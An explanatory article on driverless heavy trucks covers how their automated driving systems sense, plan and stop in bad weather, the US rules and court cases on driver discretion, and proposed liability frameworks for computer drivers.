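# Driverless trucks and situations that call for human judgement

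## What is a driverless truck, and which situations call for judgement?

A driverless truck is a heavy goods vehicle that carries freight on public roads with nobody in the cab. Most of those now in commercial service in the United States are ordinary tractors from established makers, to which a technology company has added sensors, computers, and backup steering, braking and power systems. The hardware and software that do all the driving, for a trip or part of one, are called the automated driving system (ADS).

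SAE International, a standards body, defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which many new cars offer, a person must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system drives but may prompt a person to take over. A Level 4 system drives and brings the vehicle to a safe stop without a human, but only within stated conditions. In *Uber Robotaxis Are Now Driving Without Humans*, Miles (2026) paraphrases a similar definition from the US vehicle-safety regulator and adds that the limits may concern geography, roads or weather. The driverless trucks now on the road are Level 4.

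The operational design domain (ODD) of an ADS is the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive, including roads, weather and speeds. In *Driverless 18‑wheelers are on a few highways* (2026), Shannon Roberts, an engineer who studies transport safety, describes the ODD of a typical automated truck as an interstate highway in good weather. Companies widen the ODD step by step. Late in 2025, Aurora Innovation, one of the main developers, was still validating driverless operation in rain and heavy wind and expected to finish with a software release in January 2026, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*.

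### One trip from terminal to terminal

One example is a service that Kodiak AI, a Californian developer, plans to open around the end of 2026. According to NewsBreak's *Kodiak AI Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), trucks will haul goods for IKEA along a 219-mile segment of Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston. The full delivery route links a distribution centre in Baytown, near Houston, with a store in Frisco, north of Dallas, so both ends lie outside the driverless segment. Trucks of this type share the steps below, though the details vary by company.

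Before departure, people at the terminal couple the trailer, fill the tank and inspect the tyres, brakes and lights. Staff at an operations centre compare the weather forecast and road reports with the ODD, and the truck stays in the yard if ice is expected.

The ADS repeats the same cycle many times a second, beginning with sensing. Cameras pick up colours, signs and brake lights. Radar measures how fast things are approaching and works better than cameras in rain and fog, while lidar measures distances with laser light. Software combines this data into one picture of the road, with a position, size and speed for each object. Many systems also match the picture against a high-definition map, a detailed record of lanes, kerbs and signs. Such a map suits an interstate but is no use on the West Texas oilfield roads where Kodiak's system already drives other trucks. Those roads have no lane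 lines and keep shifting, as the company's chief of staff, Lauren Harper, explained in *The sophistication of autonomous driving in the Permian Basin*.

The software next predicts several possible movements for each moving object over the next few seconds and estimates how likely each one is. A car on a slip road, for example, might merge ahead of the truck, drop in behind it or brake to a halt. The planning software then generates candidate paths and speeds, rejects those that would cause a collision or break a fixed limit, and scores the rest for safety margin, progress and smoothness. Control software turns the highest-scoring path into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure. This step is harder with a loaded truck than with a car, because the trailer follows a tighter line than the cab through turns and air brakes take a moment to engage.

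A small calculation brings out how much these stages depend on one another. The distance a truck needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 65 mph (29 metres per second), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 3.5 m/s², a plausible figure for a loaded truck on a dry road, d comes to about 135 metres. If rain halves the deceleration, d rises to about 255 metres. Now let spray cut the range at which the sensors can reliably pick out a stopped car to 150 metres. To be able to stop in time, the truck has to slow to about 49 mph. The sum is trivial for a computer, but the answer is only as good as the figure for grip, which the ADS must mostly infer from indirect signs such as wheel slip, temperature and the look of the road.

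People at the operations centre monitor the truck's position and condition throughout. Some companies also let them give the ADS advice or permission, which the industry calls remote assistance, but the ADS still does the driving.

If a forward camera fails mid-trip, or fog thickens beyond what the ODD allows, a Level 3 system could hand over to the person behind the wheel. A driverless truck has no such person, so the ADS has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state used when the vehicle cannot or should not continue the trip. The truck therefore needs backup systems so that it can still stop safely after a fault. Kodiak's customers buy a new tractor and send it to Roush, an engineering firm, which installs redundant steering, braking and power. Harper expects truck makers will eventually have to install these systems on the assembly line.

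How "minimal" the risk is depends on where the truck can stop. It may be able to creep to the next exit, or it may have to pull onto the shoulder or halt in its lane. A truck halted in a live lane in fog is stable and stopped, but it may also be the most dangerous thing on the road. Parts of the oilfield have a ditch instead of a shoulder. After a stop on a highway shoulder, American rules require the driver to set out warning triangles, which a truck with nobody aboard cannot do. In October 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucking in the United States, granted an exemption that lets Level 4 trucks use warning beacons on the cab instead. The exemption runs until October 2031, according to Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* (2026).

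### Who runs trucks with nobody in the cab

The trade press calls a truck "autonomous" whether its cab is empty or has an observer aboard, so published counts may include both kinds.

Aurora is the clearest case. It began driverless freight between Dallas and Houston, later added a route to El Paso, and since July 2026 has hauled loads between Dallas and Laredo for the carrier Charger Logistics, according to 24tv.ua's *Ера далекобійників минає*. Its older trucks carried an observer at a partner's request. In its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora promised a new fleet without observers and set a goal of more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. The new trucks are based on the International LT, a standard long-haul tractor, according to Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026). They launched in July, as FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand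 autonomous freight* (2026) reported. On the second-quarter earnings call, Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, put the number of trucks in operation at 25, but only "a handful" were the new Internationals, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Most of Aurora's driverless trucks that summer were therefore of the older kind that had an observer aboard.

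By late October Aurora had built more than 20 driverless trucks that were about to join the fleet, and it still expected 200 by the end of the year, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. That expectation is hard to believe because, according to a Bloomberg photo caption accompanying Roberts's article, Aurora expected to miss its production target for the year. finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026) explains that late hardware and quality checks on components had slowed assembly. Aurora's own schedule also suggests a shortfall, since it planned to reach 20 trucks a week in early December, and four weeks at that rate would add about 80. An investor page of 4 December, *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), still listed "more than 20" trucks built or in the fleet, although it may have repeated the October figure.

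Kodiak has more experience with empty cabs, but away from the highways. In June 2026 its customer Atlas Energy Solutions owned 28 fully driverless trucks, which carry sand to oil wells in the Permian Basin of West Texas. Harper pointed out that anyone could rent a car and drive on the same roads. By the end of September Kodiak had delivered 37 trucks with its system, according to the transcript on NewsBreak, though not all of them were necessarily at work on a given day. At that time its trucks on Interstate 45 were completing their runs without the safety observer taking control, but Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) shows that the observer was still in the cab. Kodiak intends to start the service without observers with five trucks. On 1 December Fisher's *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight* (2026) described the company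 as nearing its driverless highway debut, so the debut had not yet happened.

The electric trucks of a third firm, Einride of Sweden, have no cab and so no room for an observer. *Cab-less trucks face a real-world freight test in Ohio* (Knuttson, 2026) reported in June that Einride and the carrier EASE Logistics would test them on local roads in Ohio.

Aurora and Kodiak together account for dozens of American trucks with nobody inside, and both companies talk of thousands by the end of the decade. Roberts thinks automated trucks and human drivers will probably work together for quite some time.

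### Four kinds of hard case

Highway freight has been hard to automate, even though the task is mostly to drive down a highway along a known route, as the roboticist Chris Paxton observes in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*. For years the industry seemed about to take off but did not, and by the early 2020s a number of start-ups had failed. Much of the difficulty lies in edge cases, which are rare situations, or rare combinations of common ones, that a system's designers may not have provided for. Rain, roadworks and a police officer directing traffic are each familiar, but the designers may never have tried all three at once, at night, on a stretch where the old lane markings still show through the new ones.

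Whether something counts as an edge case depends on where the truck drives. Cattle would be one on an interstate, but Harper lists cows, people and "even some cowboys" among the things a truck has to expect in the Permian Basin. Companies have also had limited chances to learn from rare events so far. Aurora had covered 440,000 driverless miles by June 2026, according to Paxton's figures. If a long-haul driver who covers 100,000 miles a year meets an event once a year, Aurora's trucks would have met it about four times on average.

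Truck drivers deal with four kinds of case in which the rules often run out.

Dangerous weather is the most familiar situation that calls for judgement. The stopping-distance formula gives a safe speed for a given grip and visibility, but a driver must still judge whether to set out at all, or whether to leave the highway at the last exit before a mountain pass while the truck stop still has room.

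When a wreck blocks the road, the only way past may be along the shoulder or across a solid line. When a road is closed, the detour may lead to a bridge that is too low or too weak for an 80,000-pound truck, and a truck that long cannot simply turn round and go back.

Equipment failures can also call for judgement. If a trailer stands overnight in wet cold, its brake shoes can freeze to the drums. A driver may notice a wheel dragging, climb out with a torch and a hammer, free the brake, and then decide whether the trailer is fit to go on. An ADS might detect the drag, but it cannot free the brake.

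The last group of situations involves people who need help or give directions, such as a flagger at roadworks, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a stranded motorist. The truck has to respond to their gestures, which sometimes contradict the signs and sometimes come from a person with no authority to direct traffic.

"Judgement" in such cases covers several abilities, including perception, practical skill and moral judgement. For example, on a January evening a car has slid off a two-lane highway into the ditch, and a woman at the edge of the road is waving both arms as a loaded truck approaches. The driver needs perception to recognise that the shape is a person, that she is asking for help rather than warning of something round the bend, and that the shine on the tarmac is ice. It takes practical skill to slow the truck on that ice without letting the trailer swing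 round, and to find a place to stop where it won't sink into the verge. Whether to stop at all is a question of moral judgement, which means deciding what ought to be done when the interests or safety of others are at stake. Stopping could get her out of the cold, but in the dark the next driver might run into the truck while she is standing beside it. Calling the emergency services and driving on would protect the traffic behind but leave her waiting in the cold.

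Better cameras would help with the first of these abilities and better brake control with the second, but neither would settle how to weigh the woman's safety against that of the people behind. Failures of perception and of judgement can look identical from outside. If the truck drives past her because its software has classed her as a signpost, the fault is in perception. But it may also drive past after classing her correctly, because engineers ranked keeping clear of the shoulder above stopping for people on it, which is a moral choice they made months earlier.

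Whether a truck with nobody on board can handle situations that no rule settles in advance depends partly on perception and skill, which engineers can test and improve. It also depends on whether an engineer's judgement beforehand, or a remote worker's at the time, can replace that of a driver in the truck.

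## What does the law leave to the truck driver's discretion?

American trucking law settles many questions before a trip begins. For example, a freight driver may drive for at most 11 hours in a shift and must then take at least 10 hours off, according to FMCSA's *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2019). But no federal regulation specifies how much snow is too much to drive in. The driver has discretion over that, meaning that the rules leave the driver free to decide what to do in each case.

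Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as the 11-hour driving limit, specifies in advance what to do. A standard, such as an instruction to drive with extreme caution, sets an aim and leaves people to work out what it requires in each case. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow described the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge or jury decides much of what a standard requires afterwards. An inspector can check the 11-hour limit against a logbook in a minute, but the limit is the same for rested and exhausted drivers. A duty of caution fits each driver better, but drivers can't be sure that a court would later agree they had been careful enough.

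### Four sentences on bad weather

The federal regulation on driving trucks and buses in bad weather is *Hazardous conditions; extreme caution* (Code of Federal Regulations, title 49, section 392.14). It dates from 1968 and is four sentences long.

The first sentence of 49 CFR 392.14, the US federal rule on hazardous driving conditions, requires truck drivers to use "extreme caution" when such conditions reduce visibility or traction. It gives snow, ice, sleet, fog, mist, rain, dust and smoke as examples, so other conditions can also qualify. The duty depends on the effect on the road, not the type of weather. A light shower that lifts oil from hot tarmac may qualify, while heavier rain on a well-drained surface may not. Wind is not listed, and a gust strong enough to tip an empty trailer can leave visibility and traction unaffected, so on a strict reading it would not trigger the duty. "Extreme"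 presumably means more than the ordinary care that every driver owes, but the sentence does not specify a speed or manoeuvre.

Drivers must also reduce speed. This looks more like a rule, because someone who enters a fog bank at 65 mph and stays at 65 has plainly broken it, but drivers must still decide how much to slow down. State handbooks for commercial drivers suggest slowing by about a third on a wet road and by half or more on packed snow. Slowing by a third from 65 mph gives about 43 mph, while the stopping-distance calculation for rain and spray gave 49. Neither figure binds a driver, who may know that the tyres are worn or that the trailer is empty and will slide more easily.

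If conditions become "sufficiently dangerous", the driver must stop and may not resume until the truck can run safely. The phrase is nearly circular, because conditions are sufficiently dangerous when the truck ought not to be moving, which is what the driver is trying to find out. The driver must also judge where to stop and when to set off again. A snowplough going by, or other trucks starting to move, is evidence that the road is fit to drive on but doesn't prove it.

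The last sentence makes an exception where stopping would increase the hazard to passengers, and lets the driver continue to the nearest point at which they are safe. That makes sense for a coach in a blizzard, but a driverless freight truck carries no passengers. The people it endangers by stopping are in other vehicles, and the exception doesn't cover them. Read literally, the rule would require an unoccupied truck in a whiteout to stop at once, even if driving slowly for half a mile to an exit would be safer for everybody. A sensible court would probably allow the truck time to find a safe place, but it would have to use its own judgement about what the sentence means.

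The regulation does not name the person who decides that conditions are bad enough to stop. FMCSA's guidance, *Hazardous conditions; extreme caution*, says that the driver, rather than the carrier (the company that runs the truck), is "clearly responsible" for the safe operation of the vehicle and for the decision to cease operation. A carrier loses money on a late load and its managers are usually not on the road, so the guidance leaves the decision to the person who can see the conditions and would be in any crash.

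### The frozen trailer

A driver who refuses to go on may still lose the job, so Congress has barred carriers from firing drivers who refuse to operate an unsafe vehicle. An incident in January 2009 involving a trucker named Alphonse Maddin tested how far that protection reaches. The facts come from *TransAm Trucking, Inc. v. Administrative Review Board* (2016), a ruling by the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The ruling became famous a year later, when Neil Gorsuch, one of the judges, was a Supreme Court nominee.

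Maddin was hauling a load for TransAm Trucking on Interstate 88 in Illinois. At about 11 p.m. he pulled over because his fuel gauge was below empty and he could not find the station TransAm required him to use. When he tried to leave ten minutes later, the trailer's brakes had locked in the cold. He reported the fault at 11:17, and TransAm's breakdown desk promised to send a repairer. He then found that the cab's heater had failed too.

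Maddin fell asleep. His cousin woke him with a phone call at about 1:18 a.m. and noticed that his speech was slurred and he sounded confused. Maddin's torso was numb and he could not feel his feet. He rang the breakdown desk again and described his condition, and the dispatcher told him to "hang in there". Half an hour later he unhitched the trailer, moved the tractor about three feet and called his supervisor, Larry Cluck, who repeatedly told him to turn on the broken heater. When Maddin said he was leaving to find help, Cluck told him either to drag the trailer with its brakes frozen or to stay with it until the repairer came.

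Maddin did neither and drove off in the tractor. The repair truck arrived less than fifteen minutes later, and he came back to meet it. TransAm fired him within a week for abandoning his load.

An administrative law judge at the Department of Labor found the dismissal unlawful. The department's Administrative Review Board agreed and confirmed an order that TransAm reinstate Maddin with back pay. TransAm asked the Tenth Circuit to overturn the decision, and the court refused by two votes to one. The court issued its ruling in July 2016 as a non-precedential order, and the version in the Federal Reporter, *TransAm Trucking v. Administrative Review Bd* (2016), is dated August.

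The statute protects an employee who "refuses to operate a vehicle" because of a "reasonable apprehension of serious injury to the employee or the public". The danger must come from the condition of the vehicle, and the employee must have tried and failed to get the employer to correct it. TransAm did not dispute that Maddin reasonably feared injury whether he stayed or dragged the trailer. The court therefore had to decide whether Maddin had refused to operate his vehicle when he drove away without the trailer.

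Judge Michael Murphy, writing for the majority, held that Maddin had refused to operate his vehicle. Congress had not defined "operate", and the Board read it to include uses of a vehicle under the driver's control other than driving. Cluck had told Maddin to operate the rig either by dragging the trailer or by remaining with it, and Maddin had refused both. Murphy compared him to a driver who refuses a dangerous instruction to leave a disabled trailer in a busy lane and moves it instead. The majority deferred to the Board's reading under the *Chevron* doctrine, by which courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court has since abandoned that doctrine, which removes the majority's main support, but Murphy reached the same result without it in a footnote, using a dictionary that defined "operate" as to "control the functioning of" something.

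Gorsuch thought the statute plainly did not protect Maddin. He took "refuse" to mean decline and "operate" to mean make a machine work, so an employee may decline to make an unsafe truck work. TransAm had given Maddin that option by letting him sit and wait, and fired him only when he chose to operate the truck in a way he thought wise and his employer did not. Gorsuch added that the majority's reading required extra words in the statute, and that a boss who lets an employee refuse to use an office computer has not agreed to let the employee write a novel on it. He suggested that Congress may have stopped short of protecting drivers like Maddin because legislators found it easier to agree on a right to sit still than on a code for when and how drivers may depart from orders.

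The legal scholar Eric Posner, in *Gorsuch's bizarre "frozen trucker" opinion*, objected that the dissent would leave many obvious cases without protection. Suppose an employer orders a driver to go dangerously fast and he keeps to the speed limit instead. He is still driving, so on Gorsuch's reading he has not refused to operate the vehicle, and he would have to stop to gain protection. This is a strong objection, because slowing down is the most common way for a driver to act on a safety concern, and section 392.14 requires it in bad weather. It does not settle how far a driver may go beyond driving more cautiously than his employer wants, and leaving a trailer on the roadside goes much further than that.

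Both opinions concern what TransAm could lawfully do to Maddin after he drove away. Gorsuch wrote that it was not the court's job to decide whether firing him was wise or kind, and the majority needed to find only that his fear was reasonable, not that leaving was the best choice. The statute could determine whether he kept his job, but he still had to decide what to do at two in the morning. The repairer could have been hours away, but turned out to be only minutes away. The fuel gauge was below empty, so the tractor might have stopped somewhere even further from help. Maddin was confused enough for his cousin to notice over the phone, so he may not have been fit to drive. Leaving the trailer could also have endangered other motorists. TransAm accused him of leaving it without hazard lights or warning devices, though it never claimed to have fired him for that. "Stay with your load" and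 "look after yourself" are both sound instructions on most nights, but they conflicted that night, and nobody had told him which came first.

A driverless truck in Maddin's position would avoid most of this dilemma, because nobody would be freezing in the cab. It could stay put and wait, which is the option Gorsuch thought the law protected, but it would still be stopped on a dark highway.

### Who decides when the cab is empty

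As late as 2017, FMCSA believed that its regulations required a trained commercial driver behind the wheel at all times. But in October 2018, the Department of Transportation announced that "driver" and "operator" need not refer only to a human. FMCSA applied this to trucks in its 2019 notice. It would no longer assume that a driver is human or that anyone is aboard when the truck has a Level 5 system, or a Level 4 system operating within its ODD.

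Treating an ADS as the driver fits awkwardly with FMCSA's guidance on bad weather. If the driver decides when to stop, and the driver may be an ADS, then the decision may fall to software, which cannot lose a licence or pay a fine. In practice, an engineer has chosen how thick the fog must be before the truck pulls over. Fog that thick may also take the truck outside its ODD, and the agency's reason for treating the ADS as the driver would then lapse just when someone has to decide what to do. FMCSA holds the carrier responsible throughout and may act against an unsafe truck whether or not a human operates it, but that power doesn't establish a standard for how cautious the truck has to be.

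In 2019 FMCSA asked the public whether a truck under the control of a Level 4 system should have to follow the operating rules in Part 392, including the one on bad weather. Its example was whether an automated driving system must recognise a railway crossing and stop before the tracks. Engineers can write a test for that fairly easily, but a test for the "extreme caution" required in bad weather is much harder to write, and the agency did not propose one.

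In its supplementary notice *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems (ADS)-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles (CMVs)* (2023), FMCSA confirmed that its driver rules should apply to remote drivers, who steer and brake a truck from elsewhere. It left open which of those rules should apply to people who only give remote assistance. The notice also lists the duties that Congress has imposed on the department, including a duty to ensure that carriers do not coerce drivers into breaking safety regulations. FMCSA understandably set that duty aside as not immediately relevant, since an ADS cannot be coerced. But a driver's power to refuse was also a check on the carrier. When the cab is empty, nobody on the road can object, and commercial pressure acts earlier, on the people who decide what weather the truck may drive in.

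Both notices were preliminary, and the agency must still publish draft rules, take comments and issue a final version. Lockridge (2026) reported in *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* that the agency was still developing the draft in September 2026. The department had released a national strategy for automated vehicles a few days earlier, but it creates no new binding obligations, according to Fischer (2026) in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*. The October exemption described in Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* concerns warning triangles and does not change the weather regulation.

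Several states have defined by law who operates a driverless vehicle. A 2017 Texas statute treats the owner of the automated driving system (ADS) as the operator when police or courts assess compliance with traffic law, even if the owner is not in the vehicle. Florida's 2019 law treats the ADS itself as the operator while it is engaged. A police officer in Texas can therefore look to the operator to pay a fine, while an officer in Florida has to find someone else who can. Neither law settles how the operator should use the discretion that a human driver had.

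### A bill to make the manufacturer the driver

Congress has considered a federal framework for automated trucks and buses as part of the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion highway bill. The manufacturer of a Level 4 or Level 5 vehicle would normally have to "assume and observe duties otherwise applicable to a human driver", so far as those duties concern real-time driving. The law firm Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* interprets this as making the manufacturer the driver for liability purposes. Existing common-law defences would remain available, and strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm without proof of carelessness, would still apply wherever it does now.

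*House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the bill takes many of its definitions from SAE International, whose concept of the driving task covers "real-time" functions and excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destination. The manufacturer would be responsible if a truck went too fast in fog. If a dispatcher sent the truck towards a forecast ice storm, that decision would still seem to be the carrier's. A human driver makes both decisions and can correct a bad departure by turning back early. The bill would divide them between two companies, and after a crash each could argue that the other had made the mistake.

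The bill would require a human operator in vehicles that carry hazardous materials requiring warning placards or that mainly carry children. *Fong autonomous trucking framework provisions pass committee*, a press release from Rep. Fong's office, presents the bill as a federal framework that would override state laws requiring human drivers in Level 4 and Level 5 trucks. Sidley finds a much narrower effect, since the bill mostly clarifies an existing procedure for the department to set aside a state safety rule, and FMCSA has seldom used that procedure. Sidley's account is more reliable because it follows the text of the provision, while a congressman's office has reason to overstate the importance of his work.

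The bill is not law. A House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026, but the full House never voted on it, despite the title of Peters and colleagues' article. Congress had extended the existing highway law to 11 December, according to Land Line's *With midterms over, it’s highway bill time*, and by early December another extension was likely, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* The bill will lapse if it has not passed by January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House. Its contents may still survive, since Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the committee, has said he will not start from scratch, according to Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026). The campaigners behind the petitions want him to abandon the bill, partly because they think it would speed the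 release of untested automated vehicles.

### How careful must a computer be?

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue safety principles for self-driving vehicles, including trucks, that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is more demanding than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. British judges already use a similar comparison when they measure careless driving against what they would expect of a competent and careful driver. The Act also makes a company, usually the developer, responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives, and provides for licensed operators to oversee journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is in charge. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

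The British principles mainly concern whether a type of vehicle may use the road and keep its authorisation. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, propose a way to decide liability for individual crashes. They argue that legislatures should create the legal category of a "computer driver" and make the manufacturer liable when a computer driver causes harm by behaving in a way that would be negligent in a human. At present an injured person may have to sue over a defective product, which can require experts to examine the software and show that a safer design was possible. Under the proposal, it would be enough to show that a reasonable human driver would have avoided the harm. The manufacturer could still argue that the injured person was partly to blame, as a human driver can now.

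Negligence law looks mainly at conduct, so the objection that software cannot be careless because it has no state of mind is fairly weak. A clumsy driver who tried his best is still negligent if he failed to brake when a reasonable driver would have.

A more serious worry is that a human is the wrong benchmark for a machine. Lidar can detect a pedestrian on an unlit road that a human driver would miss, so the human standard could excuse a collision the truck could have avoided. It could also penalise a fleet that crashes half as often as human drivers do, if its crashes come from mistakes no human would make. Widen and Koopman accept the second result. Years of safe driving do not excuse a human who runs a red light, and they see no reason to treat a computer differently. In the first case, the injured pedestrian could still bring a product claim, but this would involve the expense that the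 proposal is meant to avoid.

The standard also gives the least guidance where drivers use the most discretion. Jurors know what a reasonable person does at a red light, but few know when a trucker should give up on a mountain pass or leave a load behind. Maddin's case is little help to them, because TransAm never disputed that his fear was reasonable.

Trucks raise a further difficulty because a reasonable human driver would get out to deal with a frozen trailer brake. A court would have to decide whether the imaginary driver used for comparison can leave the cab. If the driver cannot, the standard excuses the truck for being unable to fix the brake. If the driver can, any failure to deal with a frozen brake begins to look like negligence, unless the court instead blames the earlier choice to send a truck into wet cold with nobody aboard, a decision the carrier may have made.

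## What does a driverless truck do when the weather turns dangerous?

An ADS can follow the federal instruction to stop in "sufficiently dangerous" conditions only if somebody first defines that phrase in quantities a truck can measure, such as metres of visibility. Operations centre staff make the first decision before the truck moves, and the ADS makes most of the later ones on the road.

### Setting out on a forecast

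Aurora (2026) announced in February that bad weather of all types had constrained its driverless operations in Texas roughly 40% of the time in 2025, the first year of driverless freight. The company did not define "constrained", which could cover anything from a late start to a cancelled run. Much of the disruption probably came on ordinary wet days when human truckers kept working, because Aurora had not yet validated its software for rain.

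Aurora planned for its trucks to be able to drive in bad weather with nobody aboard by the time commercial trips began, Lamba (2025) reported for Reuters shortly before the launch. The trucks started work in April 2025 without that ability, and in October the company postponed validation for rain and heavy wind by a couple of weeks, according to Trucking Dive (2025).

Since the February release, Aurora's published ODD for driverless trucks has included rain, fog and heavy wind, on both highways and surface streets. The announcement doesn't mention snow, ice or standing water. It also gives no limits, so an outsider can't tell how hard it must rain before a truck has to stop. Aurora ran more than four million tests before it cleared the software, but did not say how many involved bad weather.

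A single wind limit would be especially crude, because the danger depends on the load. The side of a 53-foot trailer has an area of about 47 square metres. By a rough calculation that leaves out the tractor, a steady crosswind of about 60 mph would tip the trailer over if it weighs 6 tonnes empty. With 20 tonnes of freight inside, it would take about 125 mph. Real trailers tip over in weaker winds, because gusts and bends add to the force. Slowing down steadies a trailer but offers limited protection, since the wind pushes nearly as hard on a parked one. Staff can therefore deal with wind best before departure, when they know what the trailer weighs and can hold back an empty one while sending a full one.

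The forecast at departure is less useful on longer routes. Aurora has validated a route of about 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix, which takes nearly 17 hours at an average of 60 mph. A human driver working alone would have to stop for the night and could check a new forecast in the morning. Staff can check the forecast for a driverless truck at any hour, but the truck is already on the road and needs somewhere to wait if the forecast has worsened.

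### Noticing that conditions have changed

An ADS can detect poor visibility by checking its own sensors. Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2023) describes how its system constantly assesses the range and quality of its sensor data. Water on a camera lens blurs the picture and makes headlights look larger. Raindrops and snowflakes reflect the lidar's light, so the truck appears in the data to be driving inside a cloud. Nozzles beside each sensor clean the lens with compressed air and washer fluid in milliseconds, but ice or packed snow can still make a camera useless until it is cleared.

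This method works whatever is blocking the view. Aurora lists dust, smoke and insects among the possible causes, and the truck can detect that it sees less far even if engineers did not foresee the particular cause. Different sensors also fail at different times. In its *AUR Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Aurora described a dust storm near Midland, Texas, in which its system used radar, which passes through dust much better than light does.

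Loss of grip is harder to notice, because a road can turn to ice while the view stays clear. Black ice looks much like a wet road to a camera. Experienced truckers watch the spray from other vehicles' tyres, and if it dies away while the road still looks wet, they suspect the water has frozen. They may also feel the steering go light. A truck's computer can measure wheel slip very precisely, but only after the wheels have started to slip.

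Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has described its winter work in more detail than Aurora. According to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), its software can distinguish snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface, and it adjusts the car's speed, acceleration and braking when it detects low traction. Each car also shares its weather observations with the rest of the fleet in its city. The company had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, practised skids on closed courses and simulated rare storms. Waymo gave no error rates, such as how often the software mistakes ice for wet tarmac.

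Despite those tests, driving in snow is not yet routine. In April 2026, Waymo was testing its newest system in Truckee, a mountain town in California, with a human driver behind the wheel, according to KUNR's *Self-driving cars test in Truckee snow as officials cite lack of notification* (2026). The company opened in Denver in September but was still testing in snow and winter conditions in late November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

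Success with cars would be only partial evidence for trucks. When a tractor loses grip on ice, the trailer can push it round until the two fold together, which is called jackknifing. Even gentle braking can cause this if the trailer is empty. Driverless trucks are also spread more thinly than driverless taxis. The next Waymo may cross the same icy bridge within minutes, but a few dozen trucks on routes hundreds of miles long will often have no recent report from the road ahead.

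In 2023, Aurora listed snow among the conditions in which its trucks would slow down and proceed with caution, but people still rode in the cab then. Its expansion plans for 2026 cover the southern United States, so its trucks will avoid most winter weather for now. Ice still occasionally forms on those routes. In February 2021, it caused a pile-up of more than 130 vehicles on an interstate in Fort Worth that killed six people.

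### Choosing a speed

Once the ADS has estimates of visibility and grip, it can work out how fast it may go. Solving the stopping-distance formula, d = vt + v²/2a, for v gives the highest speed from which the truck can stop within the distance it can see:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

If a driverless truck can see 100 metres ahead, takes half a second to start braking and slows at 2.9 m/s² (an assumed figure for a wet road), it can travel at up to about 51 mph and still stop within the distance it can see. If ice cuts the braking to 1.0 m/s², also an assumed figure, the maximum speed falls to just over 30 mph. The table gives the maximum speeds for other visibility distances.

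| Visible distance | Wet road (2.9 m/s²) | Ice (1.0 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 73 mph | 44 mph |
| 100 m | 51 mph | 31 mph |
| 50 m | 35 mph | 21 mph |
| 25 m | 24 mph | 15 mph |

Overestimating grip can cause a serious crash. Suppose the ADS classifies an icy road as wet, drives at 51 mph, and then detects a stopped car 100 metres ahead. The truck needs about 270 metres to stop on the ice, so it will still be travelling at about 41 mph when it reaches the car.

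The formula also shows that a computer's quick reactions help little on ice. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react should drive at about 45 mph on the wet road with 100 metres of visibility, about 6 mph slower than the ADS. On ice the difference is only about 2 mph, because braking takes up nearly all of the stopping distance.

The formula leaves out the traffic behind. Suppose the truck is doing 30 mph on the ice and a car comes up behind it at 65 mph. The car's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and can brake no harder than the truck. The car would gain about 140 metres on the truck before slowing to the same speed, but its driver could see the truck from only 100 metres away, so it would hit the truck. At 50 mph the truck would be safe from that car, but it could no longer stop in time for anything in front. No speed is safe in both directions, and the right choice depends on how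 much traffic there is and how fast it is going. A truck can measure both with rear-facing sensors, provided they work in the same fog.

### Getting off the road

According to Aurora's 2023 account, the truck drives normally in clear conditions and slows down when conditions worsen. If they become severe, it looks for a safe place to stop and alerts the operations centre.

Aurora's *3Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) explains that the company had to validate its trucks' behaviour in dust before it could open the route from Fort Worth to El Paso, where fast-moving storms can quickly cut visibility. The truck first slows. If its perception degrades significantly, it pulls over or, when possible, leaves the highway. By Aurora's own tests, then, a truck could get out of traffic safely in a dust storm, which is a smaller achievement than driving through one.

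Leaving the highway is usually better than stopping beside it, but exits in West Texas can be miles apart. With 50 metres of visibility on a wet road, the formula allows 35 mph, so an exit five miles away takes nearly nine minutes to reach. A driver who sees a wall of dust on the horizon can take the last exit before it while the air is still clear. An ADS that starts looking for an exit only when its sensors degrade will do so when exits are hardest to reach. Staff watching the weather radar could direct the truck to an exit earlier, if the storm appears on the radar in time.

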